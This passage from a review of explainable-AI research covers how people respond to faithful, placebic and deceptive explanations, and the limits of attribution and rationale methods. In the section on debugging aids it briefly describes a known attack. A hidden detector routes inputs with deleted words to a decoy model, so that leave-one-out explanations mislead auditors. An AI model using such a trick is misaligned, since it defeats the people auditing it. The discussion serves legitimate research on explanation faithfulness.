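Later studies suggest that people do react to highlights that look arbitrary. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), arbitrary word highlighting made a system that identifies fake reviews less credible to participants and led them to doubt its classifications. They found explanations in ordinary language clearer and more convincing. But people are reacting to words that look odd, and a faithful explanation of a fragile classifier will often highlight such words. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classification system's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them, whatever accuracy they had observed.

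In some experiments, people find an AI more convincing when it gives explanations that sound reasonable. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) takes its title from its main finding. Its participants judged news headlines and trivia after the AI called each one true or false, either with or without a reason. By contrast, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found in *My, my, how can I resist you?* that fewer people followed an AI's advice when it came with plausible explanations of low faithfulness than when it came with no explanation. Their participants were guessing whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and tended to stick to their own intuition.

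Some researchers use *placebic* explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several studies that use them. In one, on a system that recommended healthy choices, placebic explanations changed reported trust as much as real ones did. But in an earlier chess study by the same researchers, people did significantly better on tests after useful explanations than after placebic ones. So testing people's performance may reveal an empty explanation when asking about their trust does not.

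Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report a similar gap in a study that used language models in place of human readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use, some with a written explanation based on SHAP scores. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. The paper attributes the increase in confidence they produced to the presence of text rather than its content. In the first task, though, adding a written explanation to the same figures raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, a difference that was not statistically significant. It is also unclear how far the results apply to people or to text classifiers.

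An explanation that helps users perform well is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject answers with highlighted punctuation and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

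### Debugging aids and models that explain themselves

How faithful an explanation has to be depends partly on whether its reader can check it. A developer who sees odd words highlighted can insert them into another text and run the classifier again, as Nguyen Tung and colleagues did. If the label changes, the developer has found a real fault, and if it doesn't, they have lost a few minutes. The explanation therefore only needs to be right often enough to be worth checking. Ju and colleagues, who are sceptical about measuring faithfulness, still recommend more work on using attributions to clean up data and improve models.

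They also see no good reason to treat the model as a black box when using attributions. One known attack trains a detector to recognise texts with a missing word and send them to a second, unrelated model. Leave-one-out then describes the second model, while the original still makes every real prediction. Anyone who can inspect the model's structure would find the detector. A developer can do this, but an outside auditor may have access only to the model's outputs, and the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example can't run any check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's advice. In some, explanations improved the joint decisions, but never beyond what the AI achieved alone.

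The alternative to explaining a black box afterwards is to build a model that is interpretable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that such models can provide more faithful explanations, but they reply that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has tested it. Researchers had made the same claim for attention weights, and later work cast doubt on it.

Selective rationalisation is the main attempt at such a design for text, but its selectors can encode the prediction in their choice of words. Zheng and colleagues object more broadly that a rationale is not an explanation just because it consists of words, since a reader also has to understand how the selector chose them. They compare the rationale to the internal vector into which an image classifier condenses its input before making a prediction. Similar images often have similar vectors, but the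 vector is not considered an explanation because the network that computes it is a black box.

Their experiment with near-synonyms suggests that this is difficult. For the more accurate of their two models, only 29.6% of the changes to the rationale were at the replaced word. The rest were elsewhere in the sentence, often five or more words away. A reader who saw only the rationale could not have told why replacing "story" with "narrative" would affect a distant word.

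A linear model with few features avoids this problem because anyone can follow the whole calculation from the words to the label. Bogaert and colleagues' logistic regression for French news is an example, though it was less accurate than all 200 of their neural classifiers.
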